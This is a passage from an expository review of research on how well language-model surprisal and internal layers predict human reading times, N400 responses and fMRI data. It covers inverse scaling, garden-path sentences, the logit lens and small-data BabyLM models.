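Recency bias is a less drastic limit, which lets distant words fade without deleting them. A linear recency bias subtracts an amount proportional to distance from each attention score:

adjusted score = score − m × distance

Because weights depend on e^(score), this multiplies a word's influence by e^(−m × distance). If m is 0.1, a word 10 places back keeps 37% of its influence and a word 100 places back keeps less than 0.01%. *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2024) reports that transformers fit reading times better when trained with such a bias. De Varda and Marelli (2024) also improved the fit by shifting attention towards recent words, according to Oh and Linzen.

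Oh and Linzen cite an exception from Thamma and Heilbron (2025), who gave transformers a fleeting memory like people's. The models learned language better but predicted reading times less well. Evidently, weakening a model's memory is not enough to make its expectations more humanlike, and how the memory weakens matters.

Lossy-context surprisal builds forgetting into the theory. It replaces the full context with whatever the reader still remembers:

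lossy-context surprisal = −log₂ P(word | remembered context)

In a model of this kind, each earlier word has some chance of dropping out before the model predicts the next one. Hahn and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to sentences like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog. People slow down at the main verb of such sentences more than an ordinary model's surprisal predicts. Oh and Linzen report that the mismatch shrank when Hahn and colleagues reduced the influence of very common words, which readers are less likely to retain. A reader who has forgotten some of these words no longer knows exactly which verbs are to come.

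This result concerns one difficult construction, so it cannot show how much forgetting explains the decline in ordinary text. To test memory over longer stretches, Oh and Linzen propose texts that require readers to recall a short list or a character's name. Researchers would vary the length of the list and the amount of text before the item reappears. If memory explains the mismatch, a strong model's surprisal should underpredict reading times more as the amount of intervening text grows.

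### Models that must compress what they have read

If perfect access to earlier words caused inverse scaling, models without it should be less affected. Recurrent models can test this because they keep only a fixed-size summary of the text and cannot look up each earlier word. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared transformers from the Pythia family with two kinds of recurrent model, Mamba and RWKV. RWKV also has a built-in decay that gives earlier words less weight. All the models trained on the same text collection and had between about 130 million and 3 billion parameters.

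The recurrent models scaled much like the transformers. Larger models fitted significantly worse on four of the six reading datasets, and a fifth showed the same trend, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Fit generally differed much less between the kinds of model than between sizes of the same kind. On the two eye-tracking datasets, Dundee and Provo, the transformers fitted at least as well as the recurrent models at every size, so a compressed memory brought no advantage there.

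The remaining dataset showed the opposite trend, with larger models tending to fit better. Of the six datasets, only this one used sentences that psycholinguists had written to vary how predictable a word was. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that inverse scaling may be limited to certain kinds of reading study.

These results count against the idea that attention is necessary for inverse scaling, but they do not rule out memory as an explanation. A fixed-size summary can still hold far more than a reader retains, and Mamba's designers built it to keep the most useful information from very long texts. Oh and Linzen recommend renewed work on recurrent models because compression is more likely to produce humanlike forgetting. At the sizes Michaelov and colleagues tested, however, compression alone did not produce enough humanlike forgetting to have a visible benefit.

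Memory for distant words also cannot fully explain the errors on rare words. Oh, Yue and Schuler found that larger models predicted rare words better even with only nine tokens of context. That advantage must come largely from what the models learned in training.

### Garden-path sentences

Better models typically fit human reading of ordinary text somewhat worse than smaller ones do. In garden-path sentences, every model's predictions are wrong by a large factor. These sentences are rare in natural text, so researchers write their own. Timkey, Huang and colleagues ran the largest eye-tracking test so far, with 368 readers and 409 sets of surprisal estimates (*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, 2026).

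One of their sentences begins "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation". Readers first take "sent" as the main verb, but "deserves" shows that somebody sent the file to the suspect. In the control version, "The suspect who was sent the file deserves further investigation", the words "who was" rule out the first reading from the start. The difference in how people read "deserves" in the two versions measures the effect of the ambiguity. Two other constructions work similarly. In one, the ambiguous version leaves out the comma after "changed" in "Because the suspect changed, the file deserves further investigation".

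The estimates came from transformers (including Pythia models at many stages of training), Mamba and older recurrent networks. For each model, Timkey and colleagues fitted a regression to people's reading times on 40 ordinary sentences to find the slowdown per bit of surprisal. They then used that figure to predict the slowdown in the garden-path sentences. If surprisal accounts for all difficulty, the same relationship should hold in both kinds of sentence.

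Eye-tracking let Timkey and colleagues separate two kinds of reading. Forward reading time covers only cases where the eyes moved on to the right after the first look at a word. In the other cases, the eyes went back to an earlier word, which is called a regression (unrelated to the statistical kind). For these cases alone, the researchers measured go-past time, which includes the rereading, and called it regressive go-past time. The table gives averages over the three constructions, along with the largest effect that any of the main models predicted.

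| Effect of the ambiguity | Readers, at "deserves" | Largest prediction | Readers, at the next word | Largest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of regressions | +92% | +8% | +102% | +21% |
| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

When readers kept going, GPT-2's surprisal predicted the slowdown about as well as the data could show, given that the measured slowdown of 17 milliseconds had an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. The best predictions were much too small when readers went back, by a factor of eleven at "deserves" and twenty at the next word. Even the first look at the word, before readers went back, was 51 milliseconds longer, compared with a predicted 6.

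The agreement in forward reading had one clear exception. In sentences like "The suspect sent the file deserves ...", readers who moved on were still 33 milliseconds slower at the word after "deserves", three times the slowdown GPT-2 predicted. The estimates for individual sentences were also too uncertain to show whether surprisal predicts which sentences are harder.

The same split appeared in sentences that are difficult but don't mislead the reader in this way. People find "The bus driver who the kids followed" harder than "The bus driver who followed the kids". At "the", forward reading slowed by 17 milliseconds, and GPT-2 predicted 14. At "kids", regressions rose by 154%, but the largest predicted rise was 24%.

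Larger models and models with more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, matching the inverse scaling seen in ordinary text. Two of the models limited memory by using lossy-context surprisal, but their predictions were much like those of the other models and still differed from human reading. Timkey and colleagues thought that surprisal from a transformer's internal layers would probably not help with rereading either.

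### Why no plausible surprisal is large enough

Timkey and colleagues also worked out how large surprisal would have to be to explain the rereading. They made two assumptions in the theory's favour. For the slowdown, they took 12.4 milliseconds of regressive go-past time per bit, the top of the uncertainty range for the most favourable model. For the effect to be explained, they took 419 milliseconds, as a lower bound for the word after "deserves". The required difference in surprisal is then

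419 ms / 12.4 ms per bit ≈ 34 bits

With 441 milliseconds, the lower end of the interval reported elsewhere in the paper, the difference in surprisal would have to be about 36 bits. For a difference of even 34 bits, the word would have to be 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the control. The highest surprisal the most favourable model gave any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits. Even if that word had been perfectly predictable in the control, the prediction would be only 25 × 12.4, or 310 milliseconds.

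The calculation assumes that reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal. If very surprising words slow readers disproportionately, a smaller difference might be enough. Timkey and colleagues therefore compared words with the same surprisal in ordinary and garden-path sentences. For words with a GPT-2 surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, regressive go-past time at the following word averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in ambiguous ones. No curve based on surprisal alone can fit both groups, because it would predict about the same reading time for each. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the result.

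The forward reading times make it hard to believe that GPT-2 greatly underestimates how surprising readers find these words. To raise the predicted go-past effect at "deserves" from 29 to 313 milliseconds, the surprisal differences would have to be about eleven times larger. The predicted forward slowdown would then grow in proportion, from 12 milliseconds to about 130, but the actual slowdown was 17.

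This argument overlooks the possibility that readers' expectations vary, so that the same sentence misleads a reader completely on one occasion and only slightly on another. Readers who had kept the correct structure in mind would continue after a small delay, while those who had lost it would be extremely surprised and reread. Surprisal theory could then correctly predict both responses, provided that readers can keep track of fewer structures than a language model can.

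### Limiting the number of structures

Oh and Linzen suggest this as a possible reason why models show so little difficulty with garden-path sentences. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested it in May 2026. They used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict the words of a sentence together with its structure. A word's overall probability is an average over the possible structures s of the preceding words:

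P(word) = Σ P(word | s) × P(s)

A search procedure keeps only the k most probable structures after each word, and the researchers varied k from 1 to 1,000. To see why k should matter, suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", the structure in which the girl does the feeding has a probability of 0.95, and the one in which somebody feeds her has 0.05. Suppose also that the next word, "was", has a probability of 0.0001 under the first structure and 0.2 under the second.

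| Structures kept | Probability of "was" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0101 | 6.6 bits |
| Only the girl feeding the lamb | 0.0001 | 13.3 bits |

Losing the less likely structure doubles the surprisal in this example. The question is whether the increase is large enough to match readers.

The reading times came from a self-paced experiment by Huang and colleagues (2024) with 2,000 people. In sentences like the one about the girl, the ambiguity added more than 300 milliseconds of reading time in total across the word that resolved it and the next two words. GPT-2's surprisal rose by about 4 bits there. Each bit added roughly 2 milliseconds in ordinary sentences, so the predicted slowdown was about 8 milliseconds. At that rate, the 6.7 extra bits in the invented example would add only 13 milliseconds, and a 300-millisecond slowdown would require 150 bits.

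Timkey and colleagues trained 20 of these grammars, half of them on 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what children encounter. Keeping fewer structures increased the predicted effects, which were generally largest when the model kept between 2 and 10. With only one structure, the model parsed even the control sentences badly, so the difference between the two versions shrank. At every setting, the predicted slowdown was far smaller than the readers' actual slowdown.

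The researchers then sorted the 1,000 most probable structures by hand and kept only the wrong ones, in which the girl feeds the lamb. This represents a reader who has completely lost the correct structure, and it sets an upper limit on the effect any restriction could produce in these models. The predicted effects grew but were still too small by orders of magnitude. A different way of choosing which structures to drop would not help, because the models give "was" too much probability even when they have only the wrong structure.

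Results on ordinary sentences are a further problem for the hypothesis. The fit to reading times improved as k increased, with little further gain beyond about 25. If people had one fixed limit on the number of structures, the same value of k should give both the best fit to ordinary reading and the most humanlike garden-path effects, but no single value did both.

The test doesn't settle whether these grammars give impossible words too much probability. Language models learn from text that contains errors and unusual phrasing, and they rarely give any word a probability near zero. A stricter grammar might give "was" an enormous surprisal after the wrong structure. But if a reader had no structure that allowed "was", surprisal would be infinite, and the theory would predict that the reader never gets past the word. Instead, people go back, find the other structure and carry on. To explain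 how long that takes, a theory has to account for the repair as well as the surprise.

### Which failures come from stronger prediction?

Models show near-zero surprisal on repeated passages because they predict from exact wording that readers have forgotten. Weakening GPT-2's ability to use that wording made it worse at prediction and more like people. In ordinary text, models match readers better when given short contexts, which suggests that something similar contributes to inverse scaling. It is probably not the main cause, since recurrent models show inverse scaling too and readers also benefit from long contexts.

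Most of the garden-path mismatch is a failure of surprisal theory. Larger models make it worse, but using weaker ones removes very little of it. Even the largest prediction in the eye-tracking study accounts for only 29 of the 313 milliseconds at the word that resolves the ambiguity. The failure also appears in models with limited memory and in models that track only a few structures, so it shouldn't count as further evidence that language models have become too good at prediction.

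Surprisal theory still fits forward reading reasonably well, but surprisal does not explain all of the difficulty. Timkey and colleagues favour a two-stage account in which surprisal explains the routine difficulty of each word and a separate process repairs the structure when a word does not fit. A sudden rise in surprisal might signal that repair is necessary. The account would still have to predict how often readers go back and how long they reread, and current language models predict neither.

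## Do larger models still contain humanlike predictions?

The early layers of larger models still compute predictions that fit reading times well, but later layers replace these predictions before the final output. The fit also depends on the human measure. As models train beyond two billion tokens, their surprisal fits reading times worse but fits the N400 better. Brain imaging results are less consistent. Predicting text well still conflicts with matching readers, because the early layers that fit reading times best are worse at predicting the text.

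### The N400 and reading times

Studies of the N400 usually average the voltage between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a word appears, at electrodes over the centre and back of the head. A regression then predicts this average from a model's surprisal. In one analysis, Michaelov and colleagues also included as predictors the voltage just before the word, the word's frequency, its position in the sentence, its concreteness and its similarity in spelling to other words.

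In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) used surprisal from the same models to predict both N400 responses and reading times. The models were Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, taken at different points in training. The N400 data came from nine published studies, and the reading times came from four datasets, including Dundee, Provo and Natural Stories.

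| | First 2 billion training tokens | After 2 billion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading times | Fit improves with training (p = 0.03) | Fit worsens with training (p = 0.03) and with size (p = 0.03) |
| N400 | Fit stays poor | Fit improves with training (p = 0.0001) and with size (p < 0.0001) |

Further training also improved predictions of the N400 more in larger models (p = 0.04). The two measures therefore diverge at about the point where the fit to reading times peaks.

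Michaelov and Bergen also found that, on standard language tests, simple next-word prediction improved most during the first two billion tokens of training, while the models' ability to produce coherent text improved mainly afterwards. They suggest that reading times reflect surface statistics, which models learn early, and that the N400 reflects meaning more strongly.

The materials could explain part of the difference. Many N400 experiments use sentences that psycholinguists wrote to vary how predictable a word is, whereas most reading-time datasets use natural texts. In the earlier comparison of transformers and recurrent models, larger models also tended to do better on the one reading dataset with such sentences. A fair comparison of the two measures needs N400 and reading-time data from the same sentences, which a few datasets provide.

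Fitting the N400 is also different from matching people's stated guesses. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2021) found in *So Cloze yet so Far* that predictions from GPT-3 and two other models matched the N400 more closely than human predictions did. Part of this advantage may come from the cloze task, which cannot distinguish between words that nobody supplies. But the result suggests that the N400 follows the statistics of language more closely than people's deliberate answers do.

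### Expected words and related words

The N400 also responds to how closely a word's meaning relates to the words before it, even when the word is unlikely to come next. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, describe an experiment that separated this relatedness from predictability. Each version of the text ended with "Before long, he opened the menu", and the table shows the brain's response to "menu". The P600 is a later, positive swing in the brain's electrical response, which they measured between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds.

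| Opening | Is "menu" expected? | Is "menu" related to the opening? | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant. | Yes | Yes | Small | Small |
| John left the restaurant. | No | Yes | Small | Large |
| John entered the apartment. | No | No | Large | Large |

(The P600 pattern appears after a correction for overlap with the N400.)

Someone who has just left a restaurant is unlikely to open its menu, but the N400 was no larger than when he had just entered. If a model's surprisal reflected only what is likely to happen, it would be high after he had left, which would match the P600 but not the N400. If the word "restaurant" misled the model, its surprisal would be low, which would match the N400 but not the P600. No surprisal values could therefore match both responses.

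Krieger and colleagues tested three German models, with 176 million, 876 million and 13 billion parameters, on this experiment and two others. Surprisal did not consistently capture either response. Related words in the context lowered surprisal, especially in the smaller models, so it partly reproduced the N400 differences caused by relatedness. It did not reproduce the cases where the N400 difference disappeared. It also underestimated the differences between versions in both time windows.

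Yet adding surprisal to a regression significantly improved the overall fit in almost every comparison. A model's surprisal can therefore improve the fit significantly even when the model gets the pattern across conditions wrong. The N400 scaling results also rely on overall fit, which limits what they show.

In the two experiments where the N400 differed between versions, the model that fit the N400 best had 876 million parameters, while the largest had 13 billion. This is weak evidence about size, since the largest model was also trained on far more text. But if larger models are less easily misled by related words, they could fit the N400 worse on sentences like these while fitting it better on average.

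### Reading predictions from inside a model

Every layer of a transformer updates the list of numbers, or vector, that represents each word. Normally, only the vector from the last layer becomes a prediction. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the vector from an earlier layer and skips the layers in between:

P_l(word | context) = softmax(W × LayerNorm(h_l))[word]

Here h_l is the vector after layer l at the last word of the context. LayerNorm rescales its numbers to the range used in the final step. The matrix W, from the model's output layer, turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula that attention uses for its weights. Internal-layer surprisal is then −log₂ P_l(word | context).

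Early layers may represent information in a different form from the last layer, so the final step may decode them incorrectly. The tuned lens first converts h_l with a small transformation for each layer, trained to make that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Neither lens is trained on human data.

After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", an early layer might spread its probability over many cities, and a later layer might concentrate it on Tupelo. The early prediction would be closer to that of a reader who doesn't know where Presley was born.

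In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 30 models. These included Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 72 billion parameters, which are newer and stronger than the models in most reading studies. The human data covered gaze durations, self-paced reading, the N400 and the Maze task, in which people build a sentence by choosing between two next words. For every layer of every model, they measured how much surprisal improved a regression that already included word length and frequency.

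The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood per data point, multiplied by 1,000, for each fifth of the models' depth. The UCL corpus consists of single sentences from novels.

| Data | Lens | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | Logit | 14.13 | 14.78 | 14.92 | 13.38 | 9.84 |
| | Tuned | 17.10 | 16.32 | 15.39 | 13.53 | 10.49 |
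| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | Logit | 9.85 | 9.75 | 8.44 | 5.68 | 2.67 |
| | Tuned | 8.93 | 7.03 | 5.11 | 3.44 | 2.33 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | Logit | 1.18 | 3.00 | 5.69 | 12.06 | 23.77 |
| | Tuned | 9.70 | 17.56 | 24.15 | 32.86 | 39.63 |
| UCL, self-paced reading | Logit | 22.88 | 22.21 | 19.30 | 11.45 | 4.77 |
| | Tuned | 15.78 | 8.92 | 4.87 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| UCL, N400 | Logit | 56.86 | 38.04 | 22.77 | 16.07 | 22.58 |
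| | Tuned | 11.31 | 6.12 | 16.19 | 29.49 | 37.11 |

On Dundee and Natural Stories, the final layers fitted ordinary reading worst. With the logit lens, the gain in fit from the last fifth of layers was 34% below that from the best fifth for Dundee and 73% below it for self-paced reading of Natural Stories. The order reversed when people read the same stories in the Maze task, so which layers fit best depends on how reading is measured.

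Kuribayashi and colleagues relate this to timing, proposing that early layers correspond to fast responses and later layers to slower ones. Readers' eyes have usually reached the next word before the N400 peaks, and the Maze task takes longer still because people have to make a choice.

The evidence for this correspondence is mixed. A regression over all 23,154 combinations of dataset, model and layer confirmed that the N400 and the Maze task align with later layers than self-paced reading does. But for the N400 responses to the UCL sentences, the earliest layers fit best with the logit lens and the latest with the tuned lens. In an earlier version of the paper, Kuribayashi and colleagues also examined the P600 and the time readers spend on a word when they return to it. Both are slow measures, but the expected pattern did not appear.

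A simpler explanation may be that layers use different amounts of context. Surprisal from early layers resembles bigram surprisal, which is consistent with the n-gram account of reading times. Surprisal from later layers resembles that of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, the best predictor in the study. On Dundee, replacing the final layer with the best internal one reduced errors most for long and rare words, the kinds of words on which larger models' final predictions fit readers poorly.

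Kuribayashi and colleagues describe humanlike smaller models as "nested" within larger ones. This describes the fit fairly, but the finding supports the idea that stronger prediction causes the mismatch. An early layer of a large model predicts less well than the full model, as does a checkpoint from early in training, and both fit ordinary reading better than the full model does.

### Choosing the best layer afterwards

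When Kuribayashi and colleagues compared each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fitted human data at least as well as smaller ones. Across all combinations of dataset and lens, the correlation between model size and fit was positive on average. But nearly half of those combinations involved the N400, so this average alone does not show that the trend reversed for reading times. For the Maze data from Natural Stories, larger models fitted worse even at their best layer.

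Comparing models by their best layers also gives larger models an advantage, because they have more layers to choose from (the models in this study had between 6 and 80). If the layers' scores differed only by independent random noise, the best of 80 would on average be 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.3 for the best of 6. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it. As Riccio and Maturo point out, Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measure, and did not test the choice on held-out data.

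Kuribayashi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by counting how many layers did well. In GPT-2 XL, 80% of the layers fitted Dundee better than the final layer of any GPT-2 model. Around 80% was typical for models with at least a billion parameters. A lucky choice of layer cannot explain the result for these models, since a layer picked at random would usually fit better than the final one. On Dundee, however, the share was zero for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 10% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

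Choosing which layer to use for new data is the harder problem. On one of the study's datasets, made up of filler sentences from an earlier experiment, later layers fitted both self-paced reading times and gaze durations better than the earliest layers did, so always using an early layer would have failed.

Results from other languages are also less clear. Kuribayashi and colleagues tested five sizes of XGLM on gaze durations in ten languages, and an internal layer beat the last one in 43 of 50 cases. But the best layer can never do worse than the last, and with many layers to choose from, chance alone would usually favour an internal one. The change in the scaling trend is more informative. Using the best layer weakened inverse scaling in all ten languages and reversed it in four.

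*Probing for Reading Times* applied the logit lens to mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, and evaluated the fit on held-out data. It made 18 comparisons, using three eye-tracking measures on Provo and on texts in five languages. One of the last two layers fit best in 16 of them. The paper interprets this as consistent with Kuribayashi and colleagues' finding that smaller models do best at later layers. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that multilingual models process other languages partly through English in their middle layers, which could distort the predictions there. But late layers also did best on the English texts, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

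Riccio and Maturo avoided choosing a layer after seeing the results. They asked whether the course of a prediction through the model tells us anything about reading beyond its final surprisal. Their measure, resolution depth, is the average position of the changes in a word's surprisal, weighted by the size of each change:

D = Σ vᵢ × |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|

Here sᵢ is the word's surprisal after layer i, s₀ is its surprisal before the first layer, and vᵢ is the midpoint of the step between them on a scale from 0 to 1. The following words are invented, for a model with four layers.

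| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-resolved word | 16 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Late-resolved word | 16 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 5 | 0.72 |

Two words can both end with a surprisal of 5 bits even though the model settles on one much later than the other. Riccio and Maturo tested ten models on eight English datasets containing 81,957 words. Their baseline included surprisal from the final layer and from the best internal layer, which they chose using only the data for fitting the regressions. People spent longer on words that the models settled on late, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising words that the models settled on early.

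Resolution depth improved the fit on held-out data (p = 0.001), but only about 2% as much as final-layer surprisal did. The gain depended on the OneStop dataset for GPT-2 and on Natural Stories for Pythia. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of possible datasets, the average gain was no longer significant (p = 0.37). Internal layers seem to contain a little extra information about reading times, but it does not appear reliably in new texts.

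### Garden-path sentences need later layers

Early layers fail on sentences that mislead the reader. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) took surprisal from every layer of 19 GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and compared it with reading times from the self-paced experiment with 2,000 people that Timkey, Dillon and Linzen also used. The experiment covers five difficult constructions, with 24 pairs of sentences for each. One pair contrasts "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" with the clearer "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm".

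For each layer, they fitted a regression to ordinary sentences from the same experiment. They then used it to predict how much longer people would take to read "remained" and the next word in the ambiguous version. Later layers predicted larger slowdowns, closer to the ones readers showed. But every layer of every model underestimated the slowdown, so surprisal's failure on these sentences isn't limited to the final layer.

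Early layers gave "remained" almost the same surprisal in both versions. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that these layers respond mainly to nearby words, such as "the lamb remained", which look normal in either sentence. To detect the problem, a layer has to use the start of the sentence. Early layers' limited use of context, which helps them fit ordinary reading, therefore makes them miss the difficulty here.

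A second analysis measured how well each layer's surprisal fitted the reading times around the word that resolves the ambiguity. In the ambiguous sentences, the fit improved with depth in 88 of 95 combinations of model and construction. The contrast with the clear versions was often sharper in larger models. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, for sentences like the one about the girl, depth and fit had a correlation of 0.88 in the ambiguous version and −0.83 at the same place in the clear one.

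No single layer therefore works for both ordinary and difficult sentences. Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that readers might rely on shallow predictions most of the time and use more context when something goes wrong. But a transformer applies all its layers to every word, and they don't explain what would make a reader switch. Without a rule for switching, a researcher who uses early layers for easy sentences and late layers for hard ones is choosing whichever layer fits the data.

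Kuribayashi and colleagues also tested the difference between the first and last layers' predictions as a measure of effort. Larger differences generally went with longer reading times, and they often helped explain reading times even alongside final-layer surprisal. But the differences still predicted slowdowns of less than 10 milliseconds for the difficult sentences.

### Do brain images favour larger models?

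Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises in active parts of the brain. It shows where activity occurs, but its signal changes slowly, over several seconds. Several earlier studies found that larger models predict fMRI measurements better, but two 2025 studies found inverse scaling, in which larger models predict them worse.

The earlier studies predicted brain activity from the models' vectors, without turning them into surprisal. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) instead used surprisal from 17 GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models. In the first of its two datasets, 78 people listened to the Natural Stories texts in a scanner that recorded an image every two seconds. Because blood flow lags behind the words, Lin and Schuler spread each word's surprisal over the following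 seconds, matching the typical rise and fall of blood flow. In the second dataset, collected by Pereira and colleagues, small groups of people read short passages one sentence at a time.

Larger models fitted the brain responses in both the Natural Stories and Pereira datasets significantly worse (p < 0.01 and p < 0.05). The Pereira result is less secure. That dataset has only one brain response for each sentence, which Lin and Schuler predicted from the surprisal of the sentence's last word. When they averaged the responses across people, the decline remained significant for Natural Stories but not for Pereira. In 2022, Oh, Clark and Schuler had found no trend in the Natural Stories images, using fewer models.

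*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) then re-examined the evidence from vectors. Larger models have longer vectors, which in the first experiment ranged from 768 numbers for the smallest models to 9,216 for the largest OPT model. Each number is a separate predictor in the regression, so a larger model has more chances to match the human data, whether or not it has learned anything useful about language.

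Vectors from 25 models reproduced the positive trend on three of five datasets, including the Pereira images. When the analysis was repeated with eight Pythia models before any training, while their weights were still random, vectors from the larger models also predicted the human data better on four of the five datasets. Even a random network mixes the current word with earlier ones in many ways, and some of these mixtures happen to predict reading times or brain activity.

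To isolate the effect of training, Lin and colleagues subtracted each untrained model's score from that of its trained version. They did this at four depths on all five datasets. The benefit of training shrank significantly with model size in 14 of the 20 tests. On Provo and both sets of brain images, the benefit fell to about zero for models with a few billion parameters.

Trained models' scores generally still rose with size, but untrained models' scores rose faster, so the difference between them shrank. Subtracting the untrained score may understate what training contributes, because a large untrained network could already capture some of what a smaller model has to learn. Lin and colleagues checked whether the larger models had run out of room to improve, and found this an unlikely explanation for the shrinking difference.

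According to Lin and colleagues, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) controlled for vector size in another way, by selecting the same number of units from every model, and found no trend in either direction. Together, the controlled studies give good reason to doubt that larger models match brain images better because they predict better. The evidence that vectors from larger models match worse is weaker, since it depends on how studies control for vector size. For the Pereira images, the decline was significant at only one of the four depths.

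The steady improvement with scale therefore holds for the N400 but not for brain measures in general. The objection about vector size does not apply to Michaelov and Bergen's result, because they used a single surprisal value for each word. Lin and Schuler did the same but found the opposite trend in fMRI. The two methods record different things, and the experiments also used different models and texts, so the reason for the disagreement remains unclear.

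### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Evidence from behavioural studies conflicts with evidence from brain studies on whether it makes a model's predictions more or less humanlike.

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) found that surprisal from instruction-tuned models often fits reading times worse than surprisal from base models, which have only been pretrained. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues therefore left instruction-tuned models out of their garden-path study. But Aw and colleagues (2024) reported that instruction tuning brings models closer to the human brain.

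The two findings differ in the predictor as well as the human measure. The reading-time result is based on surprisal, while Aw and colleagues used vectors to predict brain activity. Instruction tuning might distort a model's final probabilities and still improve how its vectors represent meaning, so both results could be right. The problem with vector length does not apply here, because instruction tuning normally leaves the length unchanged. Researchers could test whether the measure or the predictor causes the disagreement by taking surprisal and vectors from the same models before and after tuning, then using each to predict both reading times and brain activity for the same texts.

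## Does better prediction lead to humanlike generalization?

As models see more text, they agree more often with people about which sentences are grammatical, but their mistakes do not reliably become more like people's. The strongest models also learn from far more text than any person encounters. Models trained on only as much text as a child encounters come close to people on grammar tests, but some of them barely predict reading times. Researchers can improve the fit to reading times by training models for it directly, though the models then get worse at predicting text.

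### Right answers, human errors and similar data

Generalization is what a learner infers beyond its training examples. For example, an English speaker who hears the made-up verb "veed" can produce a past tense for it, such as "veeded", "ved" or "vode". A model could generalize like a person by reaching the same right answers, making the same errors, or learning from similar data, but doing one of these doesn't guarantee that it does the others.

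BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Equal scores do not imply similar behaviour. Two learners who each get 850 of 1,000 pairs right might make the same 150 mistakes or have none in common. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only about 23 (0.15 × 0.15 × 1,000).

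People sometimes accept sentences like "The keys on the table is rusty" because they take "table" as the subject, an error known as agreement attraction. Oh and Linzen cite evidence that transformers make this error much less often. They attribute this to the models remembering earlier words better than people, who can confuse the two nouns. A model that always rejected such sentences would represent human readers less accurately, even though it would score higher on a grammar test.

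BLiMP could easily miss this difference because people who take the test see both sentences and choose one, which lets them catch mistakes they might overlook while reading. The evidence on agreement attraction also compares transformers with people, not weaker transformers with stronger ones, so it does not show whether the errors become rarer as prediction improves. Testing a model's checkpoints on agreement attraction sentences would show this.

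### Learning from a child's amount of text

People hear roughly 3 to 7 million words a year while learning their language, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A child may hear 100 million words by age 12. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 100,000 times as many words even if a token averages only three-quarters of a word. Its training text also differs in content from what children hear. About 17% of it was computer code, and web-scale collections may well include linguistics textbooks that explain the rules researchers want to test.

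This matters for an old argument about how children learn grammar. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many possible grammars, yet children settle on the right one. Some linguists conclude that children must be born with preferences that guide them. If a network without such preferences learned the same grammar from as many words as a child hears, that would be evidence against this conclusion, though it would not prove that children learn the same way. Success by a network trained on 100,000 times as many words is much weaker evidence, because the network may have seen examples that no child hears.

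Wilcox and colleagues help run BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023. Its main tracks allow 100 million or 10 million words of training text. In the organizers' 2023 corpus, about 56% of the text was transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% was meant or suitable for children. Entrants submitted 162 models that year. The table compares the winner, ELC-BERT, with a small OPT model the organizers trained on the same text, and with Llama 2, which had 70 billion parameters and a far larger training set.

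| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| OPT | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| OPT | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2 | Its full training set | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 |

The GLUE column combines two sets of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. More text improved both small models' grammar, but ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on BLiMP after training on only 100 million words. The best model was a few percentage points below people. BabyLM models did about as well on the constructions central to the debate over innate grammar as on other constructions.

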